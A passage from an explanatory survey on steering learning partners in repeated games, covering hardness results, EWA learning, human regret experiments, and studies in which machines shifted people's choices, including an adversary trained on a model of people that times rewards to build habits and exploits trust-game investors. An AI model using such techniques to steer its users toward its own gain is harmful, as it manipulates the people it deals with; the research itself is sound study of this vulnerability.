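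In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) give the agent a more modest goal. They stress that mean-based learners are slow to forget, so large changes take many rounds. For example, an agent that has played an action in half of the past 1,000 rounds can raise that share to 51% by playing it in each of the next 21 rounds, but to reach 90% it must play it in each of the next 4,000.

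Their algorithm therefore makes only small changes to the agent's average past play. It looks for nearby points where the learner's response changes and moves to whichever side gives the agent a higher payoff. It stops at a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where no small change of strategy would gain the agent much. Under assumptions that rule out some awkward games, the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in the required accuracy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the exponential dependence can't be avoided.

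A local equilibrium may give the agent less than the Stackelberg value, as the equal split does in the demand game. If an agent that has always claimed 5 occasionally claims 6, the learner keeps claiming 5 and the agent loses the rounds in which their claims clash. An agent that judged only by the effects of small changes would therefore keep claiming 5. To get more, the agent has to know or guess that the learner will eventually lower its claim if the agent keeps claiming more.

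### Why the best plan can be hard to find

Now suppose the agent knows both the learner's payoffs and its learning rule. If the agent only wants its Stackelberg value, it can quickly compute what to do. For each of the learner's actions, it solves a linear program to find its own most profitable strategy among those that make that action a best response. It then picks the most profitable of these strategies.

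Plans that change over time are harder to find. Deng and colleagues described the best plan against a mean-based learner as a path through the space of its totals, but left open how to find it. Later work shows that no method can find it quickly (in a polynomial number of steps) for every game unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but can't always find quickly.

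Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, proved a result of this kind for fictitious play. They built a game from a well-known hard problem, which is to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. If such a route exists, the agent can score in every round, and otherwise it must miss at least one. The proof therefore concerns a difference of only one point of reward. Fictitious play also doesn't guarantee low regret.

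Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) removed both limitations in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. Their learner uses multiplicative weights, a no-regret algorithm, and the agent's loss grows in proportion to the length of the game. They used a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2, because even finding a nearly shortest route is hard in that version.

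*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* extends this to mean-based learners in general, as long as they stop playing trailing actions soon enough. It also lets the agent use mixed strategies, which might have made planning easier, since they make the Stackelberg calculation easy.

The proof relies on independent sets. Imagine a host who knows which pairs of guests quarrel and wants to invite the largest group in which nobody does. In a large network of guests, this is hard even to approximate. The paper builds a game in which a profitable plan amounts to a guest list. The learner has one rewarding action for each guest, and the agent scores only by "harvesting" a guest while the learner plays that guest's action. With one choice of numbers, the plan goes like this:

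1. The agent plays a setup action until every rewarding action has a total of −100 in the learner's record.
2. It "activates" one guest for 150 rounds, which raises the total of that guest's action to 50 and puts it ahead of all the others.
3. It harvests that guest for 50 rounds and earns about 1 in most of them. Each round lowers the total by 1, so it ends at 0.
4. It moves on to the next guest.

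For each pair of guests who quarrel, the learner also has an "alarm" action, which gives the agent no reward. The alarm's total is −150 after the setup and rises by 1 whenever the agent activates either guest. After the agent has activated one of them, the total is 0, which is harmless. If the agent activates both, the total reaches 150 and the learner plays the alarm instead of the rewarding action. Each guest also has a separate alarm, which stops the agent from collecting reward from the same guest repeatedly.

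The agent therefore earns about 50 for each guest in a group without quarrels, so its best plan is to work through the largest such group. A fast way to find near-best plans in all such games would also solve the hard problem about guests. Dividing each round among many guests doesn't help, because the paper shows how to extract a group without quarrels from any plan, and the size of that group limits what the plan can earn.

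### Where planning is easy

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent hardly has to plan. It can play the best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round. This earns it at least the value of the game per round, which is the average score it could guarantee against any opponent. In total, no plan can earn more than that value times the number of rounds, plus the learner's total regret. If the regret is at most 100 points over 10,000 rounds, this method comes within 100 points of the best possible plan.

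Assos and colleagues found the exact best plan against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights in zero-sum games. The plan is a single fixed strategy, and a computer can find it quickly. They also showed that its total gain over the value of the game is at most log(m)/η, where m is the number of the learner's actions and η is its learning rate. With three actions and a rate of 0.01, the limit is about 110 points, however long the game lasts. Planning is easy here partly because the possible gain is so small. The demand game is not zero-sum, since both sides lose when their claims clash.

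Small games are easy for a different reason. In the hardness proofs, the number of actions grows as a power of the number of rounds. Assos and colleagues (2025) explain why such proofs can't be extended to much smaller games. A method can take longer in a game with more rounds and still count as fast, so if the payoff table is tiny compared with the length of the game, the agent has time for a very thorough search.

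That search can be manageable in a game with three claims. A learner who uses fictitious play, or multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate, responds only to how often the agent has made each claim, not to the order. Over 1,000 rounds, there are about 168 million possible sets of counts. A laptop can find the best claim for each set by working backwards from the last round, which takes about half a billion simple steps. With 100 claims instead of three, the number of sets would have more than 140 digits.

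A learner's limitations can also make planning easier. Assos and colleagues cite an efficient method that Masoumian and Wright developed for learners with a small, bounded memory.

The hardness results also concern the worst case. The game with the guests depends on carefully tuned payoffs, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* leaves open whether small random changes to those payoffs would make planning easier. In some types of game, such as the auctions that Braverman and colleagues studied, researchers have found simple plans that work very well.

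An agent that can't find the best plan may still profit from steering the learner with a much worse one. In the Top–Bottom game, the agent earns 990 over 1,000 rounds if it switches to Bottom after round 500. It still earns 788 if it switches 100 rounds too late and 392 if it switches 100 rounds too early, whereas open commitment would earn it nothing.

### Which limit is tighter?

Not knowing enough about a person usually limits an agent's ability to steer them towards a convention more than computing power does. Everyday bargaining often involves only a few options. In the simple convention games, the agent can't do better than committing openly, so it doesn't need to search for a complicated plan. A long negotiation over many issues offers far more possible moves, and the agent may never find the best plan, but it could still settle for a good one.

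A mistake about payoffs can ruin even the simplest plan, such as when the agent holds out for 6 against someone who has a better offer elsewhere. More computing power doesn't help the agent tell apart two people with different interests who have behaved identically so far. An agent that wants more than its Stackelberg value needs to know even more, because it has to predict when the learner will change behaviour as well as what the learner would eventually settle on.

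This limit is weaker for an agent that has already learned from other people. Zhang and colleagues and the work on probing consider an agent that has to discover a single learner's payoffs while playing against it. A company's agent may already have dealt with thousands of similar people, so it could act on averages without knowing what any one person wants. In the demand game, suppose some learners have an outside offer of 4.5, the agent can't tell which, and it can't replace a partner who leaves. If the agent expects 1,000 more rounds, switching to 6 gains it about 850 if the learner gives way and loses it about 5,000 if the learner leaves. Switching therefore benefits the agent on average if no more than about one learner in seven has such an offer.

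An agent with that many partners could also learn by trial and error which behaviour works, without estimating anyone's payoffs. Either way, it relies on new partners responding to experience much as earlier ones did.

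## Do people learn in the ways these results assume?

The steering plans so far assume a learner with a fixed rule, such as fictitious play or multiplicative weights. Economists have tested such rules by having people play the same game many times and checking which rule best predicts their choices. People resemble the idealised learners only roughly, and some try to steer their partners too.

### Experience-weighted attraction

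Someone who follows fictitious play considers what every action would have earned. In the simplest reinforcement models, by contrast, people learn only from the payoffs they actually received. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two ideas in a rule known as EWA. Each action b has an "attraction", A_t(b), which the learner updates after every round:

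A_t(b) = [φ × N_{t−1} × A_{t−1}(b) + w × r_t(b)] / N_t

N_t = ρ × N_{t−1} + 1

As before, r_t(b) is the payoff that b would have brought in round t. The weight w is 1 for the action the learner played and δ for every other action. The learner then plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × A_t(b)), so if λ is large it nearly always picks the action with the highest attraction. The other parameters have the following meanings:

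- φ sets how long the past counts. If φ is 0.9, a payoff from ten rounds ago has about a third of the weight of the latest one.
- δ, which is not a discount factor here, measures attention to forgone payoffs, meaning what the learner could have earned by acting differently.
- ρ determines whether attractions behave like totals or averages. They are running totals that fade with time if ρ is 0, and weighted averages if ρ equals φ.

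With δ = 1, φ = 1 and ρ = 0, the attractions are the simple payoff totals that a mean-based learner uses, and the rule is multiplicative weights. If ρ is 1 instead, the attractions are averages over the whole past, and a learner who always picks the action with the highest attraction follows fictitious play. With δ = 0, the learner ignores forgone payoffs and reinforces only the actions it has taken.

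Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, which means that people gave a forgone payoff about half the weight of a real one. Their estimates of φ were generally between 0.8 and 1, and those of ρ ranged from 0 to φ. EWA generally predicted better than pure reinforcement or rules like fictitious play, although the latter did better in some constant-sum games.

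In *Functional EWA*, Camerer, Ho and Chong replaced most of these parameters with functions of the player's experience, leaving one to estimate. They compared the new version with other theories on seven games and later added three more. One of the two versions of EWA usually best predicted data not used to fit the models. The family that includes fictitious play fitted worst of the learning models, though still better than a model of noisy equilibrium play.

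### How forgetting changes the agent's prospects

Suppose again that an agent and a learner have shared equally for 100 rounds of the demand game, and the agent then claims 6 every time. If the learner follows EWA and always makes the claim with the highest attraction, the agent has to hold out for about this many rounds before the learner drops to 4:

| | φ = 1 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
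| **δ = 1** | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| **δ = 0.5** | 150 | 9 | 5 |

The 25 rounds in the first cell are the same as for fictitious play. For φ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, we can ignore the division by N_t, because it doesn't affect which attraction is highest. By the end of the equal sharing, the attraction of claiming 5 has levelled off at 50, and that of claiming 4 at only 20, because the learner gives half weight to the payoff of 4 it could have had. Once the agent claims 6, the attraction of claiming 5 shrinks by a tenth each round while that of claiming 4 stays at 20, so the learner concedes after nine rounds.

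Forgetting therefore makes a person easier to move to a new convention, and inattention to forgone payoffs makes them harder to move. At the extreme, when δ = 0, the learner doesn't find out that claiming 4 would have worked unless it happens to try that claim.

Forgetting also spoils the plan that earned the agent 990 in the Top–Bottom game. With φ = 0.9, the learner's bad experience with Mid fades quickly after the agent switches to Bottom. The learner plays Right for only six rounds before it moves to Mid, so the agent earns 12 from the switch, however long it prepared. Returning to Top to prepare a second switch would lose the agent more than 12, because it would lose 2 in every round that the learner still played Right.

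The range of estimates for φ includes 1, so some groups of people may forget very little. Two people who learn according to EWA may also never settle into stable play. *Towards a taxonomy* (2021) notes that EWA describes real players relatively well in several classes of games, and studies when play under EWA reaches an equilibrium and when it cycles or becomes chaotic.

### Do people avoid regret?

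Some of the theorems hold whatever rule people follow, as long as their regret ends up low. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, measured people's regret in a laboratory version of the auctions in which search engines sell advertising space. They put 120 people into groups of five, and each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Players could change their bids at any time. Higher bids won positions that attracted more clicks. Each player received a random value per click, between 21 and 45 coins.

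The players did learn, as their regret fell during the session. In the second half, it averaged between 10% and 20% of what their best fixed bids would have earned, depending on the payment rule and on whether they knew their own value. But players differed widely. Those with the highest value missed out on less than 6%, and those with the lowest value on more than 50%, although the latter had little to gain, so their loss in coins was smaller than the percentage suggests.

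The low-value players bid too much. Since they got their values at random, differences in ability or education can't explain this. Nisan and Noti suggest that these players were frustrated at repeatedly ending up in the worst positions, so they kept trying to win. If the same happens in bargaining, people in a weak position may hold out for longer than any of the rules above predict.

The players also did not settle into a stable pattern. They changed their bids more often as the session went on, even when they knew their value and were playing under a payment rule that made it best to bid that value whatever the others did. Under the other payment rule, a player could in principle have beaten the best fixed bid by varying their bids over time, but none of the 60 people who played under that rule did so.

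The evidence from real advertisers is harder to interpret. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, analysed a week of bids from nine advertisers on Bing. They couldn't observe what a click was worth to an advertiser, so for each ad they chose the value that made the bids look as good as possible. About 30% of the ads in an account had almost no regret. Losses on the rest were spread fairly evenly up to 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, perhaps because the bidders were still learning. The true losses could be larger, because the method assumes the value most favourable to the advertiser. They also chose accounts that changed their bids often and so probably used software, which makes this a test of bidding programs more than of people.

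A weaker assumption fits people better. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) assumed only that people are more likely to behave in ways that leave them with less regret. They tested this on 108 sessions of 200 rounds each, in games with two actions per player. For each test, they hid one payoff and inferred it from how people had played. Their method calculates the regret each possible payoff would imply, then averages the payoffs, giving exponentially less weight to those that imply more regret. In one session where the hidden payoff was 10, this method gave an estimate of 10.2, compared with 13.7 from assuming the players had reached an equilibrium and 13 from assuming the lowest possible regret.

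Over all 108 sessions, the new method's average error was 2.04, compared with 2.84 for the lowest-regret method and 2.99 for the equilibrium method. It also did better on the auction data. To steer a partner, an agent has to know what the partner wants, and here ordinary behaviour reveals some of that. But an error of 2 is large when payoffs are around 10. An error of the same relative size in the demand game would be about 1. An agent could then mistake an outside offer of 4.5, which would make the learner leave, for one of 3.5, which would not.

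A steering agent also has to predict how someone would respond to a situation that hasn't occurred yet. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports that Noti and Syrgkanis did this for online advertising auctions in 2021. Their regret-based method predicted behaviour after a change, such as a change in supply, better than classical methods did. This result may not extend to steering, because people may behave differently once they suspect that a partner has a plan.

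Low regret would still not be enough to stop an agent from getting more than its Stackelberg value. People would need low swap regret for that. Nisan and Noti compared players' results in the auctions only with what their best fixed bid would have earned, so they did not measure swap regret.

### People who teach

All these rules describe players who only react. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) extended EWA to a population in which some players are "sophisticated". These players forecast what the others will do and best-respond to the forecast. The farsighted ones look several rounds ahead and choose the plan with the highest discounted payoff, even if they lose at first in order to teach the others.

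Camerer and colleagues fitted this model to two kinds of experiment. In beauty contests, players pick numbers and the one closest to a given fraction of the average wins. In repeated trust games, a player can build a reputation with partners who don't know that player's true interests. The mixed model described and predicted behaviour better than EWA alone. In the trust games, it also predicted behaviour better than an extension of the standard theory of reputation, in which partners try to infer what type of player they face. The better fit suggests that a model in which everyone merely adapts is incomplete, though it doesn't prove that any particular person was teaching deliberately.

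An experiment by Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010), which Schipper describes, gives more direct evidence. Each participant ran one of two competing firms, and a computer ran the other. The computer always chose the best response to the person's last output, as Ana did at first. A firm that made a units while its rival made b earned a × (108 − a − b). If the two firms made so much that the price fell to zero, each lost 1 per unit it made.

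If both firms learn their best responses, they make 36 units and earn 1,296 each. A person who commits to 54 units leads the computer to make 27 and earns 1,458, which is the most that any single output can bring. One participant earned more than that on average by repeating a cycle of four outputs, and Schipper found that the cycle was extremely close to the best possible plan. An illustrative cycle of this kind looks like this:

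| Round | Person makes | Computer makes | Person earns | Computer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 34 | −108 | −34 |
| 2 | 68 | 0 | 2,720 | 0 |
| 3 | 54 | 20 | 1,836 | 680 |
| 4 | 40 | 27 | 1,640 | 1,107 |
| Average | | | 1,522 | 438 |

In the first round the person floods the market at a small loss. The computer predicts that this will continue, so it produces nothing in the second round and the person has the market to themselves. The person then cuts back gradually as the computer's output recovers, and floods the market again before it catches up. The computer remembers only one round, so forgetting doesn't protect learners in general, even though it defeats the plan in the Top–Bottom game.

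Because this evidence comes from one participant, it shows that a person can exploit a learning algorithm in this way, not that people usually do. Schipper also cites an experiment by Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) that comes closer to a contest over conventions. In a similar market game with three possible outputs for each firm, some players gave up immediate payoffs to change their partner's later behaviour, and they used this to reach the outcome they preferred.

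People may also teach to benefit their partner, not only themselves. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) studied two games in which the equilibrium was already the best outcome a player could get through commitment, so nobody had a reason to teach anything else. Some participants helped their partners find it. Schipper quotes their conclusion that people's "willingness to teach depends on the incentives to do so." Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Learning and Sophistication*, summarise related work as showing that play converges more easily when the person being taught learns quickly.

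A player can sometimes steer a partner without foresight. Schipper showed that a player who imitates whoever earned most, with occasional random changes, can also manipulate a partner who best-responds to the previous round. So when one player ends up with better terms, an observer can't be sure that the player planned it.

### Why learners have a reason to become teachers

Schipper's theory explains why we might expect to find teachers. He treats the choice of a learning rule as a game in which each player picks one rule for all the games it might face and receives its average long-run payoff across them. If both players use one of the rules that Schipper showed to be open to teaching, either could do better on average by switching to a rule that teaches. If people inherit or copy ways of learning, a population of teachable learners is unstable, because teachers would do better and could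 spread.

A player can teach by hiding a change in her own interests. In matching pennies, both players play heads half the time in equilibrium. Suppose Rowena wins when the coins match, and matching on heads now pays her 2 instead of 1, but Colin can't see this. If her play reveals the change and they learn the new equilibrium, Colin plays heads only two-fifths of the time and she earns 0.2 per round. If she keeps playing heads half the time, so does he, and she earns 0.25.

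Schipper points out a difficulty with this explanation. Economists study learning rules because people often can't work out the best way to play a game, and choosing the best learning rule is presumably harder still. He concludes from the experiments only that some people can teach strategically.

### How many rounds do people play?

Many of the theorems describe what happens in the long run, but most dealings between people are short. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, estimate that a person in an experiment can reasonably be asked to play at most about 100 rounds. They ran eight learning algorithms, each against a copy of itself, in a prisoner's dilemma, and only three, including fictitious play, learned within that time. EXP3, a standard algorithm with a no-regret guarantee, was still doing about as well as random play.

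Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also had 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdocs, play four games, including chicken, with other people and with algorithms. Each game lasted 50 to 57 rounds. When two people played each other, their average payoffs didn't consistently rise over the 50 rounds, and many pairs never found a compromise that would have benefited both.

A rough calculation shows how little a no-regret guarantee promises over such periods. For a game with three actions and payoffs from 0 to 6, the standard guarantee for multiplicative weights limits total regret over T rounds to

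6 × √(T × ln 3 / 2)

| Rounds | Regret allowed per round |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.31 |
| 1,500 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |

In the demand game with claims of 4, 5 and 6, moving from one convention to the next is worth 1 per round. Over 50 rounds, a learner could lose more than 0.5 per round and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee becomes tight only after thousands of rounds. Bidding software can easily play that many, but few people ever will.

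The theorems about no-regret learners therefore apply best to automated bidders, although many of those in the Bing data still seem to be learning. They apply much less well to a person in a short negotiation. The experiments support a weaker assumption, that people gradually adjust to a partner who keeps behaving in the same way. That is enough for an agent to lead many of them to a convention, provided that they don't try to teach the agent instead and that the relationship lasts long enough for the agent to make up what it loses while leading them there.

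With the typical values of φ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the agent gives up 5 in each of nine rounds and then gains 1 per round, so it breaks even after 54 rounds, about the length of the games Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran. Breaking even would take just over a year if the agent negotiated with someone once a week, and two weeks if it did so four times a day.

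## Have machines steered people in experiments and in markets?

If people gradually adjust to a partner who behaves consistently, a machine should be able to steer them by choosing actions that will change how they behave. Researchers have tested this on people in laboratory games, and in some of them the machine gained at the person's expense. But none of the games described below has rival conventions, so they don't test whether a machine can lead people from one convention to another.

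### A game with a cursor and a bar

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people play against a machine in a web browser. The person chose a number, h, by moving a cursor between −1 at the left edge of the window and +1 at the right. The machine chose a number, m, which the person never saw. The height of a bar on the screen showed the person's current cost, and the instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible. The machine had its own cost to minimise:

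person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

Each side gets a score that depends on both numbers, and a lower score is better. The two sides' interests are neither the same nor directly opposed.

Chasnov and colleagues chose these functions so that different theories of how the two sides interact would predict different results. The costs below follow from the formulas:

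| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each number is the best response to the other. In the human-led Stackelberg outcome, the person accounts for the machine's response to the cursor. With consistent conjectures, each side correctly predicts how the other's number will change in response to its own and chooses the best number given that prediction.

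Each of the three experiments had 20 participants, and no one took part in more than one. Every participant received $2 regardless of performance.

### A faster machine helps the person

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly moving m in whichever direction would lower its own cost at that moment. In this game, this meant closing a fixed fraction of the gap between m and h 60 times a second. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven speeds. At one of the slowest, the machine took almost four seconds to close half the gap, while at the fastest it copied the cursor immediately. They also tested a machine that never moved from −0.2.

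People ended up close to −0.2, the Nash equilibrium, against the machine that never moved, and close to 0.2, the human-led Stackelberg outcome, against the fastest machine. The person's cost is 44% lower at the Stackelberg outcome than at the Nash equilibrium, while the machine's cost is the same at both.

Speed mattered because a fast machine's reaction becomes part of what the person experiences when they move, so the person can learn to use it. Suppose both numbers are at −0.2 and the person tries moving the cursor to −0.1. If the machine stays where it is, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so the move looks like a mistake. If the machine follows at once, the cost falls to 0.116, so the person keeps going.

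This resembles the slow-partner advantage. The fast machine acted like Ana when she always gave the best reply to Ben's last claim, and the person became the leader without committing to anything. But people must have done more than adjust to the machine's current number. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if both sides had used gradient descent on their own costs, the machine's speed would not have changed where play settled. They reproduced the result in a simulation where the person tries a small move, waits for the machine to react, and then decides which way to go.

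### Predicting the person's reply can backfire

The machine in the second experiment could, to some extent, anticipate the person's responses. It followed a rule of the form m = L × h, where the slope L sets how strongly the machine reacts to the cursor. In each pair of 20-second trials, it added a small constant to m in one trial but not the other, then compared the two to estimate how the person's number changed when its own number changed. It then chose the slope that would be best for it if the person kept responding that way, and repeated the process with the next pair.

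This made the machine worse off. With L = 1, theory predicts that a person lowers h by 0.02 when the machine raises m by 0.1. The machine would benefit from a lower h, so it increases its slope to about 1.17 to push h down. But a steeper rule also gives the person more influence over m, and the person benefits from a high m. So the person moves the cursor further right, and h rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The machine's predicted cost rises from 0.020 to about 0.030.

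After ten rounds of this, both sides' rules were close to those predicted for consistent conjectures, although the numbers they chose had not quite reached the predicted values. The change benefited the person and left the machine worse off.

The machine accurately estimated how people would respond to a change in m under the current rule, but it needed an estimate of how they would respond to a new rule. A model of a partner's behaviour can therefore leave an agent worse off than having no model, if that behaviour depends on how the agent uses the model.

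### Steering people to the machine's optimum

In the third experiment, the machine adjusted its rule based on results, without estimating what the person wanted. It again used rules of the form m = L × h, starting with a slope of L = 1. It played one trial with the current slope and one with a slightly different slope, giving the person time to adjust to each. It then compared its own costs in the two trials, moved the slope in the direction of the lower cost, and repeated the process from there.

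If the person always finds the best cursor position for the current rule, lowering the slope should have these effects:

| Slope L | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The person wants m to be high and can raise it by moving the cursor to the right. With a lower slope, each move raises m by less, so the person stops sooner. At a slope of 5/11, with the cursor at zero, a small move to the right raises the person's cost directly at a rate of 0.133 and lowers it through the machine's response at a rate of 0.293 × 5/11, which is also 0.133. The two effects cancel, so the person has no reason to move, and the machine has its ideal outcome.

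People behaved much as the theory predicts. The test statistics that Chasnov and colleagues report imply that the average cursor position ended at about 0.04, compared with a predicted 0.2 at the start. The machine's average cost fell from about 0.019 to about 0.004. Each person played for less than seven minutes, and the machine began with no data on human behaviour.

The person's predicted cost rises by a fifth, from 0.080 against a machine that simply copies the cursor to 0.096, which is still a third less than their cost in the Nash equilibrium. Whether the machine harmed the person therefore depends on which of these two outcomes is used for comparison.

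The evidence from this experiment is weaker than it appears. Chasnov and colleagues found no significant difference between the machine's final costs and the lowest possible cost, but a test on a small sample can easily fail to detect a difference. The sample may also have been smaller than 20. In such tests, the test statistic equals the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of observations, and the values reported for the third experiment correspond to about nine observations.

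Chasnov and colleagues also ran several variations of the experiment. In one, with 20 people, the machine started with a slope of 0, so it didn't react to the cursor. In another, with 18 people, they moved the machine's optimum to different points near the centre. In a third, they replaced the cost functions with quite differently shaped ones. Each time, people's behaviour shifted towards the machine's optimum.

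### Did the machine earn more than its Stackelberg value?

If the machine had openly committed to a fixed number m, a person's best response would have been h = m/3 − 2/15, so the machine's best choice would have been −0.08. The person would then have chosen −0.16, and the machine's cost would have been 0.016. Choosing m at random would only have raised that cost. Against real people, the machine in the third experiment got its cost down to about 0.004, lower than any such commitment would have achieved.

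This supports the second of the three claims, that steering can earn more than open commitment, but for a different reason than in the Top–Bottom game, where the learner kept playing Right long after Mid had become the better choice. In the cursor game, people chose close to the best position for each rule. The machine did better because it could commit to a way of reacting, not just to a number, and could react during the trial. Control theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. If the machine had announced its rule in advance, a person who wanted to minimise the bar would have moved the cursor to the same place.

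In the demand game, an agent would gain nothing extra from this ability, because committing to a claim of 6 already earns it the largest payoff in the table.

### Quick reactions and slow rules

The machine in the third experiment reacted to the cursor 60 times a second, like the fast machine in the first, but it chose its rule for reacting differently. The fast machine in the first experiment used the rule that was best for it given the cursor's current position, which let the person lead. The machine in the third used the rule that led people to positions that were good for it.

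It also kept each rule for a whole trial, which gave the person 20 seconds to adapt. It reacted far faster than any person could, but holding its rules fixed made it the slow side in the Red King models' sense, like M-FOS and Shaper. This result therefore doesn't contradict the slow-partner advantage.

A machine can sometimes do well just by reacting at the right speed. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar game in which the person controlled both the horizontal and vertical positions of a cursor. As before, people moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led Stackelberg outcome as the AI got faster. But the AI's cost was lowest at a middle speed, where it took about a second to close half the distance to its best response. At that speed, its cost was close to zero, the lowest possible value.

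Changing the speed helped because the AI's optimum in this game lies halfway between the two equilibria, so play passed near it on the way from one to the other. It might not have helped in a game where the optimum lay elsewhere. Where it does help, a designer could find the right speed without a model of the person, by trying several speeds and comparing the AI's costs.

Isa and colleagues also changed what people could see. One group of 30 saw a circle whose size represented their current cost, and another 30 saw a small map around the cursor, with lighter dots where their cost would be lower if the AI stayed where it was. People with the map ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium. But the AI reacted to the cursor, so following the lighter dots meant ignoring its reaction. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map more when the AI was slow and its reactions were hard to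 anticipate. Extra information about people's own options can therefore make it harder for them to benefit from leading a partner that adapts.

### Training an adversary on a model of people

The machine in the cursor game learned directly from the person in front of it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead built a model of how people in general make choices and used it to train an agent, which they call an adversary. Their method has three steps:

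1. They collected choices from people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then trained a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. Such a network keeps an internal summary of everything that has happened so far and updates it after every choice.
2. They froze this model and let the adversary practise on it. The adversary learned by trial and error which sequences of rewards or events led the model to behave as the researchers wanted.
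3. They tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the model followed each person's choices as they made them, and the adversary used its internal summary to decide what to do next.

The adversary therefore did all its practice on a simulated person, and the simulation needed data from only a few hundred real ones:

| Task | People in training data | People tested | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
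|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time | 50% if people chose both equally |
| Responding or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with random order |
| Trust game, adversary maximises its earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more | Random repayments |
| Trust game, adversary seeks equal earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

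In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't favour one by giving it more rewards. It still got people to choose the target square 70% of the time.

The adversary steered people's choices mainly by timing the rewards. In simulations, it rewarded the target when the person was likely to choose it, and placed the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Once someone had formed a habit of choosing the target, the adversary could use up the other square's rewards without the person noticing. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the habit going and saved rewards for later. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded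 the target more often. When people tended to switch after an unrewarded choice, it placed a reward on the other square just after they had tried it, when they were about to switch back.

These results support the first claim, that an agent can lead people to behaviour chosen in advance. They provide little evidence about the second, because the adversary had no earnings of its own in this task and neither square was better for the person overall.

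The second task was mainly a test of attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose the order of the symbols without access to anyone's responses, and it put more of the rare ones near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. People made about 23% more errors than with a random order. The adversary exploited a general pattern in people's performance rather than their responses to a partner.

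### A trust game with real money

The third task comes closest to bargaining. In each of ten rounds, the person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and chose how many to invest with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary then returned none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the tripled amount. If the person invested all 20 units and the adversary returned half of the resulting 60, both sides ended the round with 30.

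Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded how people invested when repayments were random. People generally invested more after a generous repayment. To earn as much as possible, an adversary therefore has to repay enough to encourage later investments, even though each repayment reduces what it keeps.

The adversary trained to maximise its earnings started with high repayments, then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to three-quarters to encourage them. In the last round it returned nothing, since there were no later investments to encourage. It earned significantly more than a player who repaid at random. This is strategic teaching of real people, and it follows the same pattern of generosity and then exploitation as the auction that Braverman and colleagues designed.

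Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train an adversary to equalise the two sides' total earnings. It repaid more, people invested more as the game went on, and the earnings gap was smaller than with random repayments. As with the shaping algorithms, the effect on the partner depended on the goal the researchers gave the agent.

The trust game results don't show whether the profit-seeking adversary earned more than it would have through open commitment. If it had committed to returning slightly more than a third of the tripled amount on average, a person who cared only about money would have invested all 20 units every time. The adversary would then have kept almost 40 units per round, or almost 400 over the game. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* charts simulated earnings of about 260 to 300 units across different training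 settings, and the adversary earned slightly less with real people. But real people might not have invested everything even if they had known about the commitment.

### How much the model matters

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested what happens when an adversary has the wrong model. In the task with the two squares, they trained one adversary on the model of human choices and another on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action's value and updates it from the rewards it receives. They then swapped the adversaries' targets in simulation:

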